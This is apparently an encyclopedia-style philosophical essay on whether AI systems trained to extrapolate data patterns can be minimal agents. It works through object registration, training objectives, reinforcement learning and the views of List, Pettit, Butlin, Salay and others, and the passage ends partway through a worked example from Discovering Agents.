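# Can AI systems trained to extrapolate patterns in data be minimal agents?

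## What the claim says, and what minimal agency requires

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. A person reaching for a cup is an agent. The simplest kind, a minimal agent, is a system that represents how its surroundings are, has purposes for how they should be, and acts to make them match those purposes.

Philosophers dispute whether artificial intelligence (AI) meets even that modest standard, and one argument against it is based on how engineers build AI systems. Most current systems are bottom-up learned systems, whose behaviour comes from repeated adjustment to data rather than from rules or object categories written by a designer. The sceptical claim is that such a system only extrapolates patterns, producing whatever output the regularities in its past data make likely. On this view, it does not pick out particular objects,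 keep track of them and act on them for a purpose, so it is not an agent even in the thinnest sense.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to this claim, but he is discussing a more demanding kind of agency. He says that bottom-up systems solve their tasks by extrapolating data patterns over repeated rounds of training, and he concludes that engineers would have to design such a system specifically to register objects before it could have an intermediate kind of agency. He thinks systems with hand-written rules lack this kind of agency too. It sits in the middle of a scale he proposes. At the bottom is a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), which says that an agent is distinct from its environment, actively regulates its exchanges with that environment, and does so according to its own norms or goals. A living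 cell meets this definition, and Longin argues that every AI system does too, although Barandiaran and his colleagues are sceptical. At the top is human action, which has to be caused in the right way by beliefs and desires. Longin thinks no current AI system is capable of it. Anyone who says that learned systems are not even minimal agents therefore goes further than Longin.

### The basic account of agency

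The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a suitable definition of agency in *Group Agency* (2011), which asks whether companies, courts and states can be agents over and above their members. They needed an account that did not presuppose a human mind, and their motivating example was a robot. On their account, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on that basis. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives the example of a person who goes to the kitchen because they believe there is tea there and desire to drink some. He puts "beliefs" and "desires" in quotation marks when he states the general conditions, since the states need not resemble human ones.

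Pettit (2023) retells the robot example in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's goal is to put certain objects upright on a flat surface, such as a table top. Its receptors continually scan the table and must detect whether any glass, cup or bottle is standing or lying on its side. When the robot finds a fallen bottle, it has to adjust its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. It then wheels over to the bottle, grasps it and levers it up.

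On this account, the robot's purpose is the result that its behaviour reliably brings about from many different starting points. Pettit requires this variety. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but it copes with only one kind of change, the angle of the light, and he finds it implausible to call the plant an agent. A thermostat is hardly a better candidate, since it responds to one quantity in one way. Pettit does not require the purpose to have a particular origin. A system may pursue its goals because somebody designed it to or because some process selected it for pursuing them, so training could, at least in principle, be the source.

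The robot can fail in two ways. Poor lighting may mislead it about a bottle's position, so that it acts sensibly on a false representation. Pettit calls this an epistemic failure. Or it may represent the bottle correctly and then knock it off the table, which is a practical failure. Both are failures of an agent, because a system must represent the bottle to misrepresent it and must have a purpose to fall short of one. List and Pettit add that an agent's attitudes must fit with one another. A robot that represented the same bottle as both upright and fallen would fail this requirement even before it moved.

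One way to tell whether a machine has representational and motivational states is to look only at its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes this approach, which he calls the intentional stance, and counts a system as an intentional agent if treating it as one is a useful way to predict what it does. Another way is to look inside the system for states that carry the information and steer the behaviour. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea argues that behaviour supports the attribution of goals only if it is coherent, so the behavioural test already requires some coherence. But a system with real inner representations could still pursue one goal in a way that wrecks another a moment later. Shea concludes that anyone who defines agency by inner representations must add coherence as a further requirement, and that the need for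 it grows as the machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex.

Some philosophers think List and Pettit's account omits something essential to agency. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) objects that an agent must scrutinise its own ends and desires. List and Pettit add practical reasoning and critical reflection later in their book, but the objection is that they don't explain how these capacities fit with the basic account. If the objection is right, the robot is not an agent, and neither are many animals. That is a reason to keep the word "minimal", but it does little to support the claim about pattern extrapolation, which denies learned systems even the basic kind of agency.

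### Object registration

The robot has to register particular objects, not just sense that its surroundings have changed. Object registration means picking out something as a single thing, attributing properties to it, and keeping track of it as it moves, changes or goes out of view. The bottle example shows why it helps to consider these abilities separately.

Picking out an object means treating some of the light and dark patches on the robot's receptors as one bottle, distinct from the table and the glass behind it. Attributing properties means assigning "fallen" to the bottle and "upright" to the glass. A system could detect a bottle, a glass and something fallen, yet wrongly take the glass to be the fallen object. Researchers call the correct pairing of properties with objects binding. Tracking means continuing to treat the bottle as the same object while it rolls, looks different as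 the robot approaches, or is hidden by an arm. Re-identification means treating an object as the same one encountered before, not just a similar one.

The robot does not need to re-identify objects. If somebody swaps the bottle for an identical one while the robot is switched off, the robot will still achieve its purpose by setting the replacement upright, because its purpose concerns any fallen object on the table. A robot whose purpose was to return each guest's own cup would fail if it could not re-identify cups. So how much object registration a system needs depends on what it is trying to do, and evidence that it can do one part of object registration is not evidence that it can do the rest.

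The term comes from work on how infants and animals anticipate what others will do. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, asked what a creature without the concept of belief could represent that would let it keep track of another's beliefs. They proposed registration, a relation between an individual, an object and a location. An individual registers an object at the place where it last encountered the object, which roughly means having it in view. The registration is correct if the object is still there. If the object is no longer there, the individual will act as though it were. In an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), infants saw an adult who was present when a piece of melon went into one box and absent when it moved to another. The infants' looking times indicated that they expected the adult to reach into the original box. On Butterfill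 and Apperly's proposal, the infants could have formed this expectation by representing where she had registered the melon, without representing her belief about it.

They also allow that some creatures may track types of thing rather than particular things. A scrub-jay that hides food from a rival probably cares about keeping worms in general, not one particular worm, so it may track where the rival has seen food of that type, which would fall short of re-identification.

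In Butterfill and Apperly's hands, registration is something that one creature ascribes to another. Longin turned it into a requirement on the agent itself, and he kept the part about reading others' goals, so that his agent must also work out what the things it observes are aiming at. This makes his test a hard one. He excludes even belief-desire-intention systems, which are programs that record the state of the world and pursue built-in goals, on the ground that they attribute no goals to anything else. List and Pettit's robot attributes no goals to bottles. It would fail Longin's test and pass theirs. (The philosopher Tyler Burge uses "registration" in yet another way, for a state that carries information about the surroundings without representing them.)

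### How a bottom-up system learns

Nearly all current bottom-up learned systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. The training program compares this prediction with the piece that really came next, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times with more text.

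Suppose that the text so far is "The bottle had fallen over, so she set it" and that the next word is "upright". The network gives "upright" a probability of 0.20. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct word:

loss = −ln(0.20) ≈ 1.61

A probability of 0.50 would have given a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero. To reduce the loss, the training program calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each word's score, the raw number from which the network computes the word's probability. The slope is the probability minus 1 for the correct word, and just the probability for every other word. The table uses invented figures to show the result of moving each score against its slope, with a step size of 0.5.

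| Next word | Probability before | Slope of the loss | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.40 |
| upright | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.31 |
| back | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.14 |
| on | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| all others, taken as one | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 |

The loss falls from 1.61 to about 1.18. In a real network, one example usually changes the loss far less, because the program adjusts the weights that produce the scores, and the same weights are also used for every other sentence.

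The calculation involves only words and probabilities, not the bottle itself. After an enormous number of such steps, the network may or may not contain an inner state that tracks the bottle through the story. That depends on what training produced, and nobody can determine it from the loss.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system acts and the training program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. Nobody supplies the correct output at each step. Suppose the bottle robot learned this way, with a reward of 1 whenever it set an object upright. At first it would move more or less at random. When a series of movements happened to end with a bottle standing, training would make those movements more likely in similar situations, including the early ones that earned nothing by themselves. Training programs commonly discount later rewards. With a discount factor of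 0.9 per step, a turn of the wheels three steps before the reward receives credit of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, follows the philosopher Patrick Butlin in treating this as a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to do things for the sake of what they make possible later. Dung also distinguishes systems that learn only which action tends to be rewarded in which situation from systems that learn what each action leads to, represent the value of the possible outcomes, and choose the action with the highest expected value. He counts only the latter as goal-directed in the more demanding sense.

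During pre-training, a network's predictions do not affect which text comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the situation it must respond to next. "Pattern extrapolation" is therefore a fair description of pre-training but a strained one of reinforcement learning. Longin's description of bottom-up learned systems nevertheless covers both, since both methods produce such systems.

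### Four kinds of system

Discussions of whether "AI" is an agent often fail to distinguish between systems that differ in the respects that matter to the question. A pre-trained predictor is a language model that has had no training beyond pre-training, and it continues the text it is given. Even this kind of model may have a goal in an undemanding sense. Dung holds that the best way to predict the behavior of a sufficiently complex pre-trained predictor is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately.

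Developers typically make a chat model by training a predictor further on example conversations and then using reinforcement learning, with rewards from people's ratings or automatic checks on its answers. The model is no longer purely a product of prediction, although most of what it has learned came from prediction. Dung argues that it falls short of agency for two reasons that do not concern its training. It does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt, so it lacks even minimal autonomy, and it produces only text that a human must then act on, so it cannot affect the world by itself.

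His verdict on affecting the world applies to unaugmented language models. But many models now run inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model memory, tools and a repeating loop of observation and action. A model in a scaffold can run a program, read the error message and try again. Its weights may be identical to those of the chat model, and if so, any difference in agency must lie in the model and scaffold together.

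A game-playing system that learns by reward acts continuously without prompting, which is enough for minimal autonomy on Dung's account, though he rates its effect on the world as low because its world is virtual. A robot that achieved its goals in physical surroundings without human help would rate high on effect. The sceptical claim is most natural for a pre-trained predictor and much less obvious for a robot that learned by reward to set bottles upright, since such a robot would behave just like List and Pettit's example of an agent.

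### Three strengths of the claim

The statement that AI systems trained to extrapolate patterns are not minimal agents can mean any of the following:

1. No present system of this sort is a minimal agent.
2. No system trained in this way could be one.
3. Such a system could be one, but only if its designers built certain capacities into it.

The claim about present systems is the easiest to test because researchers can examine those systems. It might be true only because today's systems are too limited, in which case we could infer little from it about the next generation. The impossibility claim requires an argument that no quantity or variety of training could produce what is missing, and one learned system that met the conditions for minimal agency would refute it. That system would not necessarily refute the design claim, because its designers might have built the crucial capacities in.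 Longin holds a version of the design claim. He thinks future hybrid systems that combine learned components with explicit structures could arguably reach the kind of agency he describes.

Much then depends on what counts as building a capacity in. An engineer might reserve a separate part of a system's memory for each object, which is clearly design. But an engineer might also choose training data or rewards on which a system can do well only by keeping track of objects, and let the network learn how to do so. Shea allows that engineers could supply coherence of purpose through either architecture or training. If the choice of training counts as design, the design claim is nearly empty, because almost any capacity a trained system acquires would count as designed in. The claim is substantive only if it means that learning does not produce these capacities unless designers first give the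 system a structure made for them.

### Agency, personhood and moral status

The threshold matters because several accounts treat agency as a first step towards personhood (having rights and responsibilities) or moral status (having interests that count). List argues that AI systems, like corporations, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents and hold limited rights and legal personhood. The political philosopher John Rawls conceives of a person as someone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and it is hard to see how anything without purposes could have either. Dung suggests, more tentatively, that his account of agency may help to settle whether agency contributes to the moral status of non-human beings. Minimal agency alone does not establish personhood or moral status. List distinguishes intentional agency, which his three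 conditions define, from the more demanding moral agency, and he thinks a stronger moral status for machines might need to be considered if they became conscious, a possibility he calls very hypothetical. The robot that sets bottles upright satisfies List and Pettit's basic conditions, but it cannot judge whether its actions are right or wrong, and meeting those conditions does not imply that it feels anything.

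## The case that pattern extrapolation does not register objects

The argument for the sceptical claim has several steps, and a critic can accept some while rejecting others. The version below is a reconstruction, because Longin discusses a more demanding kind of agency and the other writers who defend parts of the argument draw their own conclusions.

1. A minimal agent must register at least some of the objects it acts on.
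2. Training rewards a bottom-up learned system only for fitting patterns in data.
3. A system can fit patterns in data without registering any object.
4. Nothing else in such a system supplies object registration.
5. So such a system is not a minimal agent.

List and Pettit's bottle robot can plainly register objects, but according to this argument, the usual way of building AI would leave that ability out. If the argument is sound, larger models will have the same defect, since they get more of the same training. The argument does not depend on whether machines are alive, conscious or free.

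### Which steps are conceptual and which are empirical

The requirement that a minimal agent register objects is a claim about what should count as an agent, so no experiment on an AI system could refute it. The best support for it comes from cases like the bottle robot, which could not set a bottle upright without keeping track of the bottle.

Yet not everyone who works on agency includes anything of this kind among its minimal conditions. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, summarises a symposium where three speakers proposed such conditions. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre asked for interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, asked for a boundary between the agent and its environment, a capacity to influence that environment, and goals whose outcomes matter to the agent. Jeff Sebo asked for goal-directed behaviour,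 interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. As Facal reports them, none of these lists mentions tracking objects.

Sebo places beliefs, desires and the ability to represent the world one level above minimal agency, in what he calls intentional agency. List and Pettit's basic agent belongs on that level because it has states that represent and states that motivate. A sceptic who adopted Sebo's terms could therefore accept that a learned system is a minimal agent but use the registration argument to deny that it is an intentional agent.

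The premise about training describes engineering practice, and it fits pre-training better than reinforcement learning. The sceptic can make it fit both by claiming only that the score depends on the system's outputs, whether predictions or actions, and not on whether the system registered anything in order to produce them. This weaker premise is enough for the argument if the next premise is changed to say that a system can produce outputs that score well without registering any object.

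That next premise is about what is possible, so a single example is enough to establish it. Whether something other than training supplies registration is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems. Engineers can reserve part of a system's memory for each object, or connect a model to cameras and a body. Railton (2026), in *Living with Artificial Agents*, describes AI development as moving towards systems that perceive their environment and select actions in light of internal goals, to overcome the limits of training on language alone. A system may perceive its surroundings without registering particular things in them. But the more such additions engineers make, the less a sceptic can assume that nothing other than training supplies registration.

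Two other arguments against AI agency sound similar but need separate answers. Butlin denies minimal agency to image classifiers, spam filters and translation tools, all of which learn from examples with the correct answers supplied. He argues that this kind of training does not give rise to goals, whereas reinforcement learning does. He therefore distinguishes between two kinds of learned system, while the registration argument treats them alike. Miyahara (2026), in *Artificial agency and the requirement of individuality*, argues that chatbots are not agents because they lack individuality, meaning that there is no single thing to be the agent. A chatbot that could keep track of objects might still lack individuality in this sense.

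### Two cups and a coin

Suppose two identical cups stand side by side on a table. Someone puts a coin under one and then, in full view, slides the cups past each other so that they swap places. A system has to identify which side the coin is on.

A system could answer in at least three ways. A classifier of appearances takes the latest image and gives the answer that best fits images of that kind. A system that remembers places stores where the coin went in and keeps giving that answer. A tracker of individuals keeps a separate record for each cup, labels one of them "hides the coin", and updates that cup's location as it moves.

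| Moment | Latest image | Classifier of appearances | Memory for places | Tracker of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin goes under the left cup | Coin visible on the left | Left | Left | Left |
| Cups stand still | Two identical cups | A guess | Left | Left |
| Cups have changed places | Two identical cups | A guess | Left (wrong) | Right (correct) |

More training would not help the classifier, because the final image looks the same whether or not the cups changed places, but the correct answer differs. Any rule that gives one answer per image must therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. If the coin starts on each side equally often, such a rule will be right half the time.

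The system that remembers places can look competent. If the cups change places in 10 per cent of the training trials, it will be right in the other 90 per cent, and a developer who saw only that score might conclude that it keeps track of cups. In a new test where the cups change places every time, its score would fall to zero. So a system can fit its data well without following either cup, which is what the sceptic's premise about possibility requires.

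The tracker succeeds partly because it binds the coin to a cup, rather than to a place or a look, and partly because it has seen the cup move along a continuous path. The example separates the two systems only because the cups are identical and the movement is visible. If the cups were different colours, the classifier could find the coin without binding or tracking, provided that it had learned which colour went with the coin. The tracker would have to guess too if the swap took place behind a screen.

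The classifier fails here because it receives one image at a time, which is a limit on its input and not on learning. A learned system that received the whole video would have the information it needed. With one swap, it could easily succeed by memorising patterns. But if there are 20 moments at which the cups may or may not change places, there are 2 to the power of 20 possible sequences, or a little over a million. A system that stored a separate answer for each sequence would need a table with over a million entries, while one that updated a record after every swap could handle any number of swaps. Longer and more varied sequences therefore make it harder to score well without doing something like what the tracker does.

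However, a system could succeed without tracking the cups, by recording only which side the coin is on and reversing that record at every swap. Hiding a coin and a key under two of three cups would rule out this shortcut and force the system to keep something closer to a separate record for each hidden object. Failure at a well-designed version of the task is thus fairly strong evidence that a system is not tracking individual objects, but success is weaker evidence that it is.

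### From "need not" to "does not"

The premises about training establish that a learned system need not register objects, but the conclusion requires that it does not register them. Similarly, a pupil could get full marks in a multiplication test by memorising the answers, because the marks depend only on whether the answers are correct. It does not follow that a pupil who got full marks memorised them, since the pupil may have learned to multiply instead.

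The argument is still invalid if the sceptic adds that nothing else supplies registration. That premise rules out other sources, such as a memory that engineers designed for objects, but not the possibility that training itself produced the ability as one of several ways to score well. If the sceptic takes "nothing else" to include whatever training may have produced, the argument becomes valid, but the sceptic then assumes most of what the argument was meant to prove.

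The argument could be repaired by making it about probability. Perhaps training tends to find the easiest solution, and that solution usually does not involve registering objects. The 90 per cent case makes this plausible for some data, since remembering places is simpler than following cups and scores nearly full marks. It is much less plausible for data like the case of 20 possible swaps. The repaired argument therefore has to be made again for each kind of system and training, and evidence about one system may not apply to another.

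Even without that repair, the premises imply that a good training score is not enough to establish that these systems are agents, so the burden of proof falls on people who call them agents. To show that this burden cannot be met, a sceptic needs more than these premises and must argue that this sort of learning could never produce registration.

### Kinds and individuals

Salay, in *An Unconventional Look at AI*, argues that machine learning systems deal with kinds of thing and never with individual things. Her main example is a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network responds to pixel-level features that happen to go together with being a cat or a dog. It can do this only because the world contains natural kinds, whose members share many features. The method would be useless if the same low-level pattern went with cats one day and dogs the next.

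This explains the classifier's trouble with the cups. Its success depends on features that members of a kind share, and two identical cups share all of them. Those features therefore can't be used to distinguish the cup with the coin from the other one.

But Salay thinks the problem is deeper than a shortage of distinguishing features. She says that what the network processes is on a much smaller scale than what an animal perceives. The network works on pixels in very short steps, and a single action involving a medium-sized object takes thousands of those steps. She compares perceiving to jumping. When a cat jumps onto a branch, countless processes inside it make the jump possible, but only the whole cat jumps. In the same way, she holds, a whole organism perceives an object, and a model of the low-level processes alone does not. We can see from outside that the network's activity corresponds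 to the difference between cats and dogs, but for the network there are only pixels.

She concludes that such systems will always be brittle, because a change to a low-level feature that they have not met in training can make them fail. She also concludes that they will never learn to use symbols, since that takes sustained interaction with things. A child learns the word "ball" through many different situations involving balls, and has to stay engaged with each situation long enough for it to unfold. Her example of a system that does not register objects is a car that beeps as it reverses towards an obstacle. One set of sensors merely triggers another, which triggers the beeper, so the car only appears to be responding to the obstacle.

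Salay concludes that these systems are not intelligent. She does not discuss minimal agency itself, but if she is right that the systems represent nothing, they also fail List and Pettit's first condition.

The comparison with jumping supports less than she wants it to. A cat jumps even though none of its parts does. By the same reasoning, a network as a whole could deal with objects even though every step inside it operates on pixels. She also needs the premise that the whole system has no continuing involvement with anything. That is true of a classifier that labels one picture and keeps nothing, but much less obvious for a system that watches a cup move, reaches for it and adjusts its grip.

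Salay considers networks that learn about extended situations. She expects them to have little success, because situations have vastly more properties than objects do and often have no reliable statistical pattern in common. She borrows Wittgenstein's example of games, which differ in how many players they have and whether anyone wins, and which share no common set of features. However, she is predicting how far learning will go, not proving that it must stop at a certain point. She also allows that engineers might one day build an intelligent system out of a complex arrangement of these networks, if it could interact directly with objects.

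### How much registration should involve

Salay says that in humans the capacity for direct interaction with objects is sentience, the basic ability to experience the world rather than only infer it. If the sceptic's argument relied on registration in that sense, it would no longer be about minimal agency, since nobody supposes that the bottle robot experiences its bottles.

The same difficulty arises with *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), in which the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made registration a central idea. Smith holds that the world does not come already divided into objects. To register an object is to take some part of the world as one thing with properties, and this requires some distance from it. A creature that registers something can stay directed at it when contact breaks, whereas a plant that follows the light responds only while the light reaches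 it. So far, this is close to what the cup tracker does.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith sets a stricter standard for registering objects. He contrasts reckoning, the calculation at which current AI systems excel, with judgment, which involves caring whether one's picture of the world is right and taking responsibility for it. He thinks machine learning handles the world's untidiness better than earlier programs with hand-written categories did, but he denies that either sort of system takes the world to contain objects. In his view, both manipulate representations that people then interpret as being about objects. By this standard, a system could point to the right cup every time and still not register it, because it would not matter to the system whether the coin was really there.

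Smith may be right that today's systems lack judgment in this sense, but young children seem to lack much of it too. Pettit treats a related capacity, which he also calls judgment, as an achievement beyond simple belief. O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, explains that Pettit means forming and expressing beliefs only when the evidence supports them well enough. Pettit also describes percipience, the capacity to reflect on whether to accept that what we perceive is real. He presents both as distinguishing features of the human mind and suggests that conversation created the pressure for them to develop.

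An experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues shows that agents can act without this sort of reflection. The researchers gave three-year-olds two pieces of evidence, one after the other, about the location of a marble. When the second contradicted the first, the children acted on the second without looking for more evidence. Great apes in the same situation reliably checked again. The three-year-olds were capable of checking, since they did so more often when the conflict came from another child's choice. But a three-year-old who reaches for a marble on the latest evidence, without asking whether that evidence is reliable, is clearly acting for a purpose.

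The sceptic therefore has to decide what registration requires. If it requires only picking things out, attributing properties to them and following them, the bottle robot plausibly needs it, but whether learned systems have it is an open question. If it also requires having experiences or caring about the truth, it is easier to argue that learned systems lack it, but the robot lacks it too, so it cannot be a condition of minimal agency. The argument fails if "registration" has the modest sense in the first premise and the demanding sense in the rest.

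### What compression keeps

Kelly's *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* gives a different reason for thinking that patterns can never yield individuals. Training a language model is a form of compression that stores what recurs across a vast amount of text in a much smaller set of numbers. Kelly argues that what does not recur is lost.

Kelly distinguishes two kinds of structure in a text. Statistical structure is whatever recurs, such as grammar, the style of a legal opinion, or the form of a reference to a scientific paper. Indexical structure is the link between a particular statement and the particular evidence behind it. A scholar's citation points to a particular paper because the scholar read it and judged what it supported. A model learns where citations usually appear and what they look like, and it can write an accurate one. But on Kelly's view, that citation is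 only a likely continuation of the text, without the link that a reader could have followed back to the evidence.

Kelly does not expect scale to help. A larger model learns more regularities in finer detail, so its citations become more accurate and more convincing, but the same process produces them. He calls this limit the Grounding Ceiling. A search tool that finds real documents does provide a link to a source, but Kelly attributes that link to the tool. The result is a hybrid system whose text-generating part is as limited as before.

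"People hide coins under cups" is a pattern that recurs, while "The coin is under this cup" is a fact about one cup on one occasion. A sceptic could argue that if training keeps the patterns and loses the particular facts, a learned system would represent a good deal about cups in general but would not register any particular cup.

Kelly does not draw this conclusion. He argues that a model's output does not preserve a recoverable link to its evidence, but he says this leaves open whether the model's internal states can refer to things in the world. Referring to a thing and tracing a belief about it back to its source are different abilities, since a person can keep track of a cup without being able to say where their belief about it came from.

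The analogy also fails where it matters most for agency. To find the coin, a system has to follow a cup that is in front of it now, not remember a particular cup from its training. The facts about that cup arrive in its current input. Training would have to supply the general skill of updating a record of a thing when the thing moves. Occasions for using that skill recur constantly, so if compression keeps whatever recurs and helps prediction, it could keep this skill. Kelly similarly concedes that a model can learn the general role that citations play.

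A sceptic might reply that in such a case the link to the cup comes from the camera, just as the link to a document comes from the search tool. That seems right, but the bottle robot's link to its bottles comes from its receptors, and List and Pettit do not count this against it. The agent is the whole robot. If a learned network needs a camera or a stream of text to connect it to particular things, the network alone may not be an agent, but the larger system might still be one.

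Kelly's point is stronger when the particular thing is no longer present. Suppose the robot that must return each guest's own cup saw the cups last week, but has no record of seeing them and its weights have not changed since. It cannot work out whose cup this is from knowing what guests' cups are generally like. It would need a memory of that individual cup, which general training could not have provided.

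In a companion paper, *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly rejects the step on which the sceptic's argument most depends. He thinks that calling a language model a pattern matcher accurately describes its training objective but explains almost nothing about the system that training produces, much as calling a river "just gravity acting on water" would not explain the shape of its valley.

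## The case that learned systems can be agents

The main reply to the sceptical argument is that the way engineers train a system does not settle what it comes to do. A training objective specifies what counts as doing well, and there may be many ways to do well. Someone who has to predict the next line of a physics textbook will do better if they understand some physics. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that a language model could likewise come to represent the world because this would help it predict text.

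In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it a "redescription fallacy" to conclude that a model does nothing but predict words because its developers trained it to predict words. They argue that this inference ignores later training, in which developers reward the model for other things, such as being helpful. They also argue that it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

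An experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023), which Goldstein and Levinstein cite, illustrates the second mistake. The researchers trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Early in training, the network got every training example right by memorising them, but it did badly on new sums. Much later, although the objective had not changed, it developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there, and it then did well on new sums too.

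So if the reply is right, the premise that nothing in a learned system supplies object registration is false. But the experiment also supports the sceptic, because for a long time the network got perfect results on its training data without having a general method. Defenders of AI agency therefore need either evidence that training produced the relevant capacities or an account of agency that does not require them.

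### The comparison with natural selection

Natural selection favours only traits that help organisms leave descendants. Yet it produced hawks that do more than reproduce, such as following one mouse through long grass. Similarly, a training process that does not directly reward object tracking might still produce networks that track objects.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes what natural selection and learning have in common. Each involves something whose features can persist or change, an environment that provides inputs and is affected by outputs, and feedback that determines which features persist. In natural selection, that thing is a population and the features are its members' traits, while in learning it is a single system whose features include its weights.

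The most obvious difference between evolution and training is that mutations are random, whereas training moves each weight in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is unimportant, because both processes favour certain effects and so provide a standard for when something is working normally. That seems right, and training should, if anything, find useful capacities faster than random mutation does.

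A more important difference is what the two processes favour. An organism survives because of what it does to its surroundings, such as catching food or escaping a predator. The hawk's ancestors had to catch mice, whereas a pre-trained predictor only has to match existing text, such as sentences about mice. Reinforcement learning is closer to the hawk's case because the system's outputs change what it meets next.

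Natural selection also produced many organisms that are poor candidates for agency. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have some inner state that varies with the season, but Butlin finds it unappealing to call the plant an agent. The comparison with natural selection undermines the idea that only a process aimed at object tracking could produce object tracking, but it does not show whether a given network is more like a hawk or a scarlet gilia.

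### From functions to goals

Butlin's own account starts from biological functions. On a standard view, the function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection preserved it. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. A history of selection can therefore create a standard of success that nobody set.

Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows Shea in accepting that natural selection and learning from feedback do create functions. Training can therefore give functions to parts of a network. In AlexNet, an image classifier, a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas might have the function of producing the label "panda".

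However, a system can have a function without having a goal. A heart has a function but is not an agent, and Butlin says the same of AlexNet. A system has goals only if its learning uses information about how its outputs affect its later inputs, and promotes reward over a whole episode of interaction. We can then explain an output by what it made possible later. The goal belongs to the whole system because the whole system interacts with the environment.

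Q-learning, which Butlin uses as an example, shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After each move, it adjusts the estimate for that move in the direction of this error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the old estimate, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a door on the left gives no reward but leads to a lever that gives a reward of 10, while a door on the right gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system adds half of each error to its estimate.

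On the first trip through the left door, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at 0. The lever produces an error of 10, which raises the lever's estimate to 5. On the second trip, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for the right door can never exceed 1, so the system now prefers the left door. It does so because the left door leads to the lever, even though the door itself has never produced a reward.

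A language model in pre-training cannot learn this way, because its predictions do not affect the text that follows. After training, the model runs in a loop that adds each new word to its input, but Butlin says this does not make it an agent, because the loop played no part in its learning.

Whether reward training then turns the model into an agent depends on how the training works. Butlin denies that systems for solving "bandit" problems are generally agents. In these problems, a system repeatedly chooses between options with different payouts, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and its choices never change the situation it faces next. A chat model would resemble such a system if training treated each answer as one output, scored it and moved on to an unrelated question. If training treats each word as an output, every word becomes part of the next input, and the final score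 can reinforce an early word for what it led to. The model then seems to meet Butlin's condition. It would meet the condition more clearly if the reward depended on a whole conversation, because its replies would affect what the user said next.

Millière and Buckner, discussing Butlin's later work, say that many systems built on language models arguably meet his standard for agency, particularly those trained further on human preferences. Butlin has a stricter standard for desires. To have them, a system must have learned a coherent set of goals, and most of these systems get their goals from their designers.

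Some philosophers treat learning as a condition of agency, whereas the sceptic treats learning from data as the obstacle to it. Butlin takes this condition from Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour counts as action only if learning connected it to the inner state that causes it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish dispositions like the fragility of a vase from abilities that an agent acquires by practising and adjusting to feedback. They argue that reinforcement learning systems can have such abilities, whereas systems that run on classical logical rules have only dispositions of the first kind. If so, writing object categories into a system by hand would not bring it closer to agency.

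Butlin rejects the premise that a minimal agent must register objects. In an example he takes from Dretske, a bird learns to eat red pellets, and Butlin's account requires only that the bird have a visual state that correlates with red pellets being in view. The sceptic can reply that Butlin explains purposes but omits the other half of what List and Pettit require. A game-playing system might connect patterns of pixels to joystick moves to get later reward, without representing anything in the game as an object.

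Butlin's account also makes agency depend on how a system learned, which anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find hard to accept. Suppose engineers use supervised learning to train a second network to copy everything a game-playing network does. The copy would make the same moves, but Butlin says that it is not an agent, because its learning was not sensitive to what those moves led to.

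### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it does not fit the definition because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does fit, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

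Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table compares this world with two altered ones.

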